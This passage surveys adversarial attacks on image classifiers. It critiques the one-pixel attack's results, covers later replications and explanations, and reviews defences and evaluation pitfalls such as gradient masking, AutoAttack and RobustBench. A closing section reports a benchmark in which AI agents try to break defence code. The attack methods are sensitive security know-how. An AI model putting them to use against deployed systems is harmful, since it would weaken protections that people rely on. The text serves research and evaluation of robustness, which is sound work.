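Smaller steps in the search kept the changes smaller and barely reduced the success rate. Su and colleagues infer that good candidates cluster together, so a short step from one often leads to another that needs a smaller change. Such clustering would also justify calculating with coordinates, as the original attack does.

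They then tested crossover. A child inherited its parent's pixel positions with one probability and its parent's colours with another. They set each probability to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and all nine combinations had success rates between 70.9% and 72.3%. They conclude that crossover doesn't help, and suggest that a successful change needs a specific colour at a specific position, so neither is much use alone.

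The first conclusion is reasonable, but the results are weak evidence for or against the second. A child that takes both positions and colours from its parent is a copy of it. If the program followed the description, this happened 81% of the time when both probabilities were 0.9, yet the success rate was 72.06%, close to the 72.29% when both were 0.1. The search apparently had many more queries than it needed, which would hide any harm or benefit from crossover.

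Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) revised some of the figures when they published the work in a journal under the same title. Network in Network's success rates fell from about 78% to between 70% and 73%. The table gives the published results with crossover almost switched off:

| Network | F = 0.1: success, average change | F = 0.5: success, average change |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 71.86%, 20.44 | 72.29%, 24.64 |
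| Network in Network | 72.30%, 14.28 | 70.63%, 16.30 |
| VGG16 | 56.49%, 22.98 | 61.28%, 24.62 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 31.87%, 2.36 | 26.69%, 6.19 |

In their abstract, Su and colleagues pair the higher success rate for each network with the smaller average change, even when the two come from different settings. For VGG16, for example, they list a success rate of 61.28% beside an average change of 22.98, but that success rate required an average change of 24.62.

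On AllConv, the five-pixel attack changes each pixel by 20.44 per colour channel, which adds up to about 102 per channel, compared with 123 for the one-pixel attack. The total is only a little smaller, but no single pixel stands out as much. The L2 change falls from about 0.84 to 0.31.

The AlexNet result is hard to accept as reported. Changing five of 51,529 pixels by two or three brightness levels gives an L2 length of about 0.04, whereas even Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of 0.32 on a different ImageNet network. More likely, AlexNet had already mislabelled many of the 250 images. Such an image would count as a success without any attack, and the fitness function would then favour shrinking the change to almost nothing.

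Su and colleagues also plotted where the successful changes were. Most were near the middle of the image and few were at the edges, so they infer that the attack alters the main object and not the background. But the networks' design could produce the same pattern. A 3-by-3 filter covers an interior pixel from nine positions, an edge pixel from six and a corner pixel from four, so a change at the edge has fewer ways to affect the result.

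## How far the one-pixel result holds

Changing one pixel altered the label of about 68% of images in the most quoted test and about 30% in the stricter one. Later researchers have repeated the attack on other networks, and some have tested every pixel to see how much the evolutionary search misses.

### What the 68% measures

Most of the Kaggle images behind the higher figure are filler. The competition scores only 10,000 of the 300,000 images, according to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The other 290,000 are there to make it hard to cheat by labelling the test set by hand. A random sample of 500 would contain about 17 scored images.

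For these images, Su and colleagues treated the network's answer on the unaltered image as the true label, presumably because the competition doesn't publish the test labels. An image the network had already misclassified was therefore not an automatic success, but an attack that corrected the mistake, such as by changing the answer for a cat from "dog" to "cat", counted as successful. Misclassified images also tend to lie near a decision boundary, which makes the network's answer easier to change.

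The two tests also differ because Su and colleagues removed a pooling layer from Network in Network and a normalisation layer from AllConv before attacking the original images. They mention no change to VGG16, but the attack's success rate on it still fell from 63.5% to 31.4%, so the choice of images probably explains most of the drop.

### Success rates on other networks

In *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. They ran Su and colleagues' search ten times per image and compared it with their own VrdAttack, which looks for many vulnerable pixels at once. They also ran a short evolutionary search for a colour at each of the 1,024 pixels, which took 40,960 queries per image.

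| Network | Clean accuracy | Original search, ten runs | VrdAttack | Search at every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.0% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 28.5% |
| Network in Network | 91.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% | 32.1% |
| VGG16 | 86.0% | 58.4% | 60.2% | 60.0% |

The results agree to within two percentage points, so the original search probably misses few vulnerable images when run ten times. This isn't proof, because all three methods use differential evolution to choose the colour, and the search at every pixel tried only about 40 colours each time.

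RISOPA, an attack from 2024, uses gradients to find the colour. It first pushes each pixel's colour values to the opposite extreme, one pixel at a time, and ranks the pixels by the resulting probability of the target label. It then adjusts the three colour values of each of the 30 best pixels by following the gradient of that probability. In untargeted tests on 100 images for each of six networks, its success rates were within one percentage point of the original search's, and it ran about five times as fast. The rates ranged from 19% on PureCNN to 65% on LeNet, a small, old design with an accuracy of only 75% on unaltered images. On the two most accurate networks, which were about 95% accurate, the attack succeeded 25% and 26% of the time.

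These rates support the stricter of Su and colleagues' tests. They also vary a lot between networks of the same design. Zhao and colleagues' VGG16 was almost twice as vulnerable as Su and colleagues', so a success rate is a better measure of one trained network than of its architecture.

The attack's reputation for causing confident errors also needs correcting. Akhtar and Mian repeat an average confidence of 97.47% from an early version of the 2017 paper, but the later figures for the original test images are far lower, partly because the search stopped early. When the original search kept looking for the strongest result in the RISOPA comparison, its average confidence was 79% to 93%, depending on the network. One pixel can cause a confident error on a vulnerable image, but Morshed and colleagues overstate this by writing that it can do so "reliably", because most images have no such pixel.

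Su and colleagues' 16% success rate on ImageNet came from a small sample and a single network. Zhao and colleagues attacked 500 correctly classified ImageNet images and succeeded on 11.7% against AlexNet and 10.7% against ResNet50. ResNet50 was far more accurate than AlexNet on clean images (75.9% against 56.5%) but hardly more resistant to the attack.

Targeted attacks, which try to force a label the attacker has chosen, are much harder than untargeted ones. VrdAttack's targeted success rates on CIFAR-10 were 5.0% to 13.2%. On ImageNet, thousands of targeted attempts produced only 4 successes on AlexNet and 14 on ResNet50, all between closely related classes such as two breeds of dog or two kinds of ship.

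### Fewer queries

Su and colleagues' search starts from scratch on every image. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen instead prepare a search procedure in advance in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023). They start with a sketch, a short program with some of its conditions left blank, and their tool, OPPSLA, fills in the blanks using a classifier and a set of training images. The conditions depend on the image's pixels and the classifier's output, so the finished program can use the result of one query to choose the next pixel and colour.

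OPPSLA searches for good conditions by making random changes to the program and favouring those that reduce the number of queries. According to *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, the resulting attacks often need about a tenth as many queries as earlier ones. The programs also work on classifiers other than those OPPSLA built them for. Unlike a perturbation transferred from a surrogate, a transferred program still has to query the new classifier to find a pixel.

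### Testing every pixel and every value

A search can miss a vulnerable pixel, so its success rate is only a lower bound. Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, removed this uncertainty for MNIST, whose images are small and grey. With 784 pixels and 256 brightness values, each image has 200,704 candidates, compared with 17.2 billion for a CIFAR-10 image. They tested all of them on all 10,000 test images, using three convolutional networks:

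| Clean error rate | Images whose label one pixel can change |
|---|---|
| 0.22% | 2.16% |
| 0.27% | 1.02% |
| 0.33% | 0.96% |

These are the true rates for those networks, and they are far below the rates on CIFAR-10. Nam and Kil emphasise that the networks' rates are three to ten times their clean error rates. However, they counted any change from a network's original answer, even when that answer was already wrong. For the last network, up to 33 of the 96 vulnerable images may have been misclassified from the start.

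About 95% of the vulnerable pixels were directly above, below or beside another vulnerable pixel. About 95% could change the label at ten or more consecutive brightness values. Only 1.8% were on the outer edge, although the edge makes up 14% of the image.

Successful attacks tend to be close together, so a search can skip some candidates. On the most vulnerable network, testing every tenth value and skipping the outermost ring of pixels still found 99.1% of the vulnerable images in less than a tenth of the time. Nam and Kil estimated that testing only one pixel in four would find 94.5% of attacks, but when they combined this with the other two shortcuts, they found only 77.3% of the vulnerable images. The estimate was probably too high because a row of successful pixels can fall entirely between the rows that the search tests.

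*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports an earlier exhaustive search on single examples of the MNIST digits. One image had a single vulnerable pixel and another had 47. A further search tried all 741 pairs of the 39 pixels that seemed most important in each image. Some pairs changed the label even though neither pixel could do so alone, so an image without a vulnerable pixel may still have a vulnerable pair.

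### Where the vulnerable pixels are

Ordinary differential evolution gathers its candidates around the best pixel it has found. VrdAttack spreads them out by dividing each candidate's fitness F by a measure of crowding:

shared fitness = F / Σ s(d), where s(d) = 1 − d/r if d < r, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance in pixels to each candidate in the population, including the candidate itself, and r is 4 for CIFAR-10. Suppose a candidate with a fitness of 0.9 has one neighbour, one pixel away. The sum is 1 + 0.75, so the shared fitness falls to 0.9 / 1.75, or about 0.51. A candidate with a fitness of 0.6 and no neighbours stays at 0.6 and ranks higher.

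VrdAttack found an average of 37 to 42 vulnerable pixels in each vulnerable CIFAR-10 image, or about 4% of the image. Ten runs of the original search found between one and three. Zhao and colleagues also separated the main objects from their backgrounds, using a segmentation program with human help. In 61% to 67% of vulnerable images, at least one vulnerable pixel was in the background. Su and colleagues had inferred in 2018 that the attack mainly alters the object, apparently because they kept only the strongest pixel.

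Backgrounds may also explain why changing one pixel often makes a network classify a ship as an aeroplane but seldom the reverse. Zhao and colleagues found that changing a background pixel could often make a ship be misclassified this way. Sky appeared in 60 of 100 ship images, while sea appeared in only 7 of 100 aeroplane images. If a network associates sky with aeroplanes, the sky in many ship images would already raise their aeroplane score.

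Different networks have different vulnerable pixels. All three CIFAR-10 networks were vulnerable on 9.8% of images, but only 1.2% of the vulnerable pixels were common to all three. An attacker would therefore have little success copying a pixel from one network to another.

### Why one pixel can be enough

Changing one pixel barely affects the output of a linear classifier with small, evenly spread weights. In the earlier example, the correct class led by 2 and every weight difference was 0.02. Changing all three colour values of one pixel by 0.5 moves the lead by only 3 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.03.

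Real networks have closer boundaries than this example. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of only 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, while a typical one-pixel change has a length of about 0.84. If all 1,024 pixels had equal influence, the one-pixel change would move the image 0.84/√1,024 = 0.026 toward the boundary, or about 15% of the distance. To reach the boundary, the pixel would need about 6.5 times that influence. This estimate treats the network as linear and combines results from different networks, but it suggests that a moderate concentration of influence can be enough for a one-pixel attack to succeed.

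Convolutional networks can give a single pixel a large influence in several ways. A pixel is one of 1,024 in the image but one of only nine in a 3 by 3 filter's window. A large change can also activate a neuron that was inactive on the clean image, which the gradient at the clean image does not show. Some networks use max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small area, so the response to a bright dot can replace the response to the real object. Later layers may amplify the disturbance. If each of ten layers enlarged it by 30%, it would end up about 14 times as large.

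Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced the disturbance through a ResNet. At each layer, they compared the feature maps, which record each filter's response at every position, for the clean and the altered image:

propagation map = max (F_k − F′_k), over all filters k

F_k is filter k's response to the clean image, and F′_k is its response to the altered one. In a successful attack, the disturbance began at one point and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map.

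The spread is unsurprising, because each 3 by 3 layer can carry a change one position further in every direction, so 16 such layers can spread it across an image 32 pixels wide. The spread also doesn't explain why attacks succeed, since failed attacks often produced similar maps. In one failure, a strong disturbance reached the last layer but reduced the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. The direction of the disturbance must matter as well as its strength, as it does in the input image.

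Vargas and Su also moved successful changes to other pixels in the same image. The changes still worked 4.9% of the time on LeNet and 3.1% on ResNet when moved to a random pixel, and 33.1% and 31.3% of the time when moved to one of the eight adjacent pixels. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the small areas of the image to which individual neurons respond. The clusters of vulnerable pixels that Nam and Kil found support this view, although even a move to an adjacent pixel made the change fail about two-thirds of the time.

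Su and colleagues argue that small changes may not need to accumulate over many pixels to explain why networks are so sensitive. They are right that accumulation across the input can't explain a one-pixel error. But their attack changes each colour value by 123 levels or more on average, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows 8. So the one-pixel result does not test Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, which was meant to explain how changes too small to matter individually can work together.

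The whole-image attack is also far more effective. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image with a perturbation about a fifth of the L2 length of the one-pixel change, which fails on most images. Accumulation may play a part even in one-pixel attacks, because a single changed pixel alters thousands of responses inside the network, and these can add up in later layers.

### Outside the image file

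The one-pixel attack assumes the attacker controls the exact values the network receives. This is plausible when someone can edit a stored file, such as the tissue images in the medical tests. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues resized the photographs to 227 by 227 pixels before attacking them, so they changed one pixel of the network's input rather than of the original photograph.

Changing one pixel in the original photograph would often have less effect. If a program shrinks a 500-by-375-pixel photograph to that size by averaging, each new pixel combines between three and four old ones, so a change to one old pixel loses more than two-thirds of its strength. Other resizing methods might keep the changed pixel intact or discard it entirely.

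A physical attacker would have even less control. A coloured spot on an object would have to fill one pixel of the final image and line up with the pixel grid. If it were half a pixel off in both directions, it would spread over four pixels, each at a quarter of its strength. Vargas and Su's results suggest that even a full-strength spot would usually fail if it landed one pixel away from its target. A small patch is therefore more practical than a single pixel.

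### Filters, restoration and adversarial training

A median filter is an obvious defence, because it replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Suppose a 3 by 3 window in a grey image contains the values 98, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102 and 103. Changing one of the 100s to 250 moves the median only from 100 to 101. To turn the filtered pixel white, an attacker would need to whiten five of the nine pixels.

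Filtering can also detect an attack. Su and colleagues describe feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions before and after smoothing the image or reducing its number of colours. A large difference suggests an adversarial perturbation. They don't expect the one-pixel attack to evade such detectors better than other sparse attacks do, but they object that the extra processing could slow a real-time camera system.

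Smoothing can also erase real details in 32 by 32 images, where an animal's eye may be only one or two pixels wide. Restoration is meant to avoid this by repairing only suspicious pixels, usually from the colours around them, but the defender must find the right pixel without mistaking real details for attacks. Tests should also let the attacker search against the filter and the classifier together, which differential evolution can do without modification.

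Adversarial training reduces VrdAttack's success rate even when the training uses small changes to the whole image. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18 against L-infinity changes of about 8/255. The attack's success rate fell from 28.4% with ordinary training to 14.0% with PGD training and 9.7% with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Zhao and colleagues reused the images chosen for the ordinary networks, so the comparison may be slightly uneven if the adversarially trained networks misclassified some of them before the attack.

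The remaining errors also involved smaller drops in probability. On the ordinary ResNet18, a successful change to a pixel on the object lowered the correct label's probability by an average of 74 percentage points. With TRADES, the average was 5 points, so the top two labels must already have been nearly tied on the images that still changed label. However, about half of the remaining vulnerable pixels were in the background, up from 29%, and PGD training made a few pairs of classes easier to confuse.

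### Proving that no pixel works

A failed search can't prove that an image is safe, and testing every colour of every pixel takes too long for most colour images. Formal verification instead uses mathematical bounds on the network's output to prove that no allowed change can alter the label. Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone, a verifier for few-pixel attacks, at the 2023 SPLASH conference on programming and software.

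Calzone relies on the fact that if no change to a group of pixels can alter the label, no change to a smaller group inside it can either. For one-pixel attacks on MNIST, a verifier could divide the 784 pixels into 28 groups of 28 and try to prove that each group is safe. If a proof fails, it can divide that group into smaller ones and try again.

Two-pixel attacks are harder to rule out because every possible pair must fall inside at least one group. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs, and a group of 28 pixels contains 378 of them, so the verifier needs at least 812 overlapping groups. That is still far fewer checks than testing each pair separately, but larger groups give the attacker more freedom, so each proof is less likely to succeed.

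### Vision transformers

All the networks in these one-pixel experiments are convolutional. In 2023, Nam and Kil left transformers for future work, and Morshed and colleagues still list them as a research priority in their 2026 review of 32 studies. They also criticise the field for relying too much on small benchmark datasets and measuring success inconsistently.

The results for convolutional networks don't show how well a one-pixel attack would work on a transformer. Many vision transformers use patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a changed pixel is one of 256 in its patch, instead of one of nine in the window of a 3 by 3 filter. This could dilute its effect, but self-attention can pass information from that patch to every other patch in a single layer, which could spread the disturbance faster than convolution does.

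The σ-zero experiments showed that transformers are not immune to sparse attacks. But those attacks could change up to 100 colour values, enough to recolour 33 pixels completely, so we can infer little from them about how often one pixel would be enough. Running VrdAttack on transformers could measure that directly, since it needs only the model's output probabilities.

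## How attacks and defences are evaluated

The success rate of Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack depended heavily on which images they tested, and choices like this affect every published result. A defence may also do well in a test only because the attack used against it was weak.

### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the test images correctly, and an attack changes the label of 40% of those. The success rate is 40%. The robust accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, is

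0.90 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.54, or 54%

A researcher who counts every mislabelled image as a success would report 46% for the same experiment. Ranking classifiers by success rate can also put them in the wrong order. A second classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% and a success rate of 20% looks harder to attack, but its robust accuracy is only 48%.

Results also depend on the choice of target. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) judged their ImageNet attacks by whether the classifier output a randomly chosen target label, but noted that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against than targeted ones.

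A robust accuracy also applies to only one budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten of their networks moved by at least two places in the ranking. They propose ranking defences by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget. They divide this area by that of an imaginary network that, on every image, withstands as large a change as the best network in the comparison. This avoids choosing a single budget but weights all budgets equally, including some that may be large enough to alter what the picture shows.

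Researchers who run several attacks should count a defence as failing on an image if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 4 of a set of ten and another on images 3 to 6. Each alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who tries both leaves 40%. Athalye and colleagues also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

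Software defaults can weaken an attack without anyone noticing. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, runs the one-pixel attack with 10 candidates and 10 generations by default. This search tries about 110 perturbations per image, compared with up to about 40,000 in Su and colleagues' tests, so anyone who relies on the defaults will probably underestimate the attack.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

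An attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Gradient attacks often fail because of gradient masking, which had already made defensive distillation look effective. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, with a remedy for each:

- The defence includes a step without a useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real step when calculating the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the step returns nearly the same image, the attacker can treat it as if it changed nothing.
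- The defence behaves randomly, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- The defence runs a long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker searches over a different variable that avoids the chain, or uses an approximation.

Gradient masking often produces results that should be impossible. An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget should do at least as well as one with less. Athalye and colleagues therefore give five warning signs:

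- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

These signs don't cover every case, but they were useful in examining the defences presented at the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and the seventh partially.

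One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Perturbations transferred from another network reduced accuracy further, to 67%, which is the second warning sign. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to reduce it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%, so the encoding made the network less robust.

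### How one defence failed

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against such attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to hide its gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest responses and sets the rest to zero. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer kept a tenth of its responses. If k is 1 and a layer has responses of 5.00 and 4.99, it keeps the first and sets the second to zero. A tiny change to the image that raises the second response to 5.01 reverses this, and the next layer receives a completely different signal. The gradient at the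 original image does not reflect this switch, because the second response has no effect on the output there.

The defence's designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used gradient attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although restarts can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. They also tried transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can develop very different internal representations. The designers did not try attacks that query the defended network itself.

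Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. They then moved the image in a random direction and measured how far the correct label's score was above the next highest. The gap stayed almost flat, jumped, and went flat again within a change of 0.1%. A gradient describes only the flat stretch where it is computed, so the attack needed the average slope over a wider area.

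To estimate the gradient, the attack added 20,000 random perturbations to the image at each step, with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version had fallen to 0.16%. Without adversarial training, it fell from the reported 13.1% to zero. The attack took about two million evaluations per image, which is slow but allowed, since the defence claimed to resist an attacker with full access. Ordinary adversarial training keeps far higher accuracy under attack, so adding this defence had made the network less robust.

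### Detectors that attackers ignore

Some defences try to detect attacked images instead of labelling them correctly. The Odds are Odd describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores, or logits, shift more than they normally would. The paper reports a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. A simpler version of the detector then caught only 17% of the attacks. When they also made the match hold under noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

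Tests of newer detectors can also leave out attacks designed to evade the detector. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, report detecting 99.97% of successful PGD attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with only 27 false alarms among 100,000 normal images. But the attacks in their main experiments were designed only to fool the classifier. The low false-alarm rate is an advantage for everyday use, but the detection rate could be much lower against an attacker who also tries to keep the detector's score low.

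### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a strong test that researchers could run without tuning it for each defence. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss runs for 100 steps. It was the best of the attacks they tried against defences that behave randomly, but it fails when inflated scores make the gradient vanish.
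- APGD with the DLR loss aims at the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. It copes with inflated scores and was usually the strongest single attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
- FAB also aims at nine labels but looks for the smallest change. It can succeed on images that the other attacks miss, and often copes with masked gradients.
- The Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients, so it can break defences that mislead the other three. It was the strongest of the four on MNIST.

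The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on four networks:

| Network | Reported accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Defence with inflated scores, CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
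| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On the first network, the gradient attacks give nearly the same results and the Square Attack is weaker, as expected when the gradients are useful. On k-Winners-Take-All, the Square Attack is by far the strongest, which is another case of the second warning sign. FAB fails there on every image that the network labels correctly.

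On 49 defended networks without randomness, AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. In the remaining case, its result was within 0.03 points of that of a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. It shouldn't be the only test, because it left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.16%. The two teams may have attacked different versions, however. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed procedure can replace an adaptive attack, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

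### RobustBench and AttackBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of them for download. It restricts entry to keep out defences that merely disable gradient attacks. Researchers could still tune a defence to withstand AutoAttack in particular, so the organisers also invite results from adaptive attacks, according to the project's description copied on Ecosyste.ms. They want the best known estimate of each network's robust accuracy.

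*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind but criticises it for leaving out ordinary networks, which hides how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. Newer robust networks come closer to the clean accuracy of ordinary ones, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

The number of entries in a ranking can also make progress look broader than it is. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks in February 2025 came from two families or built on their weights.

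Accuracies reported in other papers may not exactly match those on the RobustBench leaderboard. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and three of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, so a half-point lead over a leaderboard entry could be due to the different test rather than a better defence.

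*AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Papers that propose a new attack usually show it beating earlier ones, but each uses its own settings and allows a different number of passes through the network. When *AttackBench* tested the attacks under the same conditions, only a few stood out. It also found programming errors that kept many implementations from finding better perturbations, or from running at all, so an attack may fail because of faulty code.

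Scionis and colleagues took their optimality score from AttackBench, but criticise AttackBench for testing attacks one at a time and giving weak attacks as much computation as strong ones.

### Adversarial training

Of the nine ICLR 2018 defences, only adversarial training and a variant of it did not rely on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy claimed for either. Adversarial training is an optimisation problem with two levels:

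minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ within the budget ]

θ stands for the network's weights. The inner level searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, and the outer level adjusts the weights so that even those perturbations cause little loss. Nobody can solve the inner level exactly for a large network, so a typical program approximates it with ten steps of PGD, updates the weights once, and moves on to the next images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each update therefore takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

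The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong, because a network trained against a weak one can learn to resist only that attack. This happened to networks with thermometer encoding, which were trained against an attack that couldn't use the gradient properly.

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues also warned that adversarial training was difficult on ImageNet. It is now routine there, though still demanding. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* uses four ImageNet networks trained with a budget of 4/255, three of them for 300 passes through the data.

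### Certified robustness

An attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might lower it further. A certificate gives a lower limit, because it proves that no change within the budget can alter the label. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network that has a certificate. At a budget of 0.3, the certificate guarantees an accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the attack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points.

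Exact proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed into a practical method in 2019, avoids analysing the network's inner workings. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is more than one half, no perturbation shorter than

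R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in L2 length can change the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the certified distance is 0.5.

The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that, for any network, the share of copies with the original label can't fall from p to below one half. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

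The certified distance is too small to cover the usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10, which allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the certified distance would be only about 0.95 even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label. With σ = 0.5, a distance of 1.74 is possible if p is at least 99.97%, but noise that strong hides much of a 32 by 32 picture. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training for large perturbations on CIFAR-10.

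### The best networks and the limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017. The Bartoldson network's accuracy on clean images is 93.68%, while the best ordinary networks are close to 100%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists it first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

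Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reported higher figures two years earlier in *MeanSparse*. They took the leading robust networks and added a step that suppresses small deviations of each feature from its average. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. Suppressing small deviations might also flatten the gradient, so these gains need to be confirmed with an adaptive attack. That may be why the leaderboard did not rank MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10.

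Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network mostly on images made by an image generator, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Part of the progress came from using computation more efficiently. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, they trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

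To find out how far more computation could go, they trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula to the loss:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Poorer artificial images increase both B and E. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Even with perfect artificial images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024.

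That prediction extends the formula to about a billion times more computation than anyone had used, and it assumes the same kind of network and training. It is good evidence that scaling up today's method alone won't be enough, but a better method could have a different limit.

People's accuracy may also have a limit near 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of these, most of the labellers chose the same wrong label as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

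A budget of 8/255 can change what people see, at least when the perturbation comes from a very robust network. Such images don't fit the definition of an adversarial perturbation, because a person would no longer give them the original label. But the close match between the two limits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study had only three participants, all from the team. They also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so perhaps a third of their errors had nothing to do with the attack.

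### AI agents that attack defences

Adaptive attacks take skilled work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do it by giving an AI agent the code of a defence against adversarial examples and measuring whether the agent can break it without help. Some of the defences are teaching exercises, and others are the original code from research projects.

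| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues' main agent | 75% | 13% |
| Agent with a stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

Of the two agents, the one that scored higher on the tidy exercises scored lower on the research code, so the exercise scores were a poor guide to performance on research code. These scores date from March 2025. AI agents have since become much better at large programming tasks, so current ones would probably break more of the real defences.

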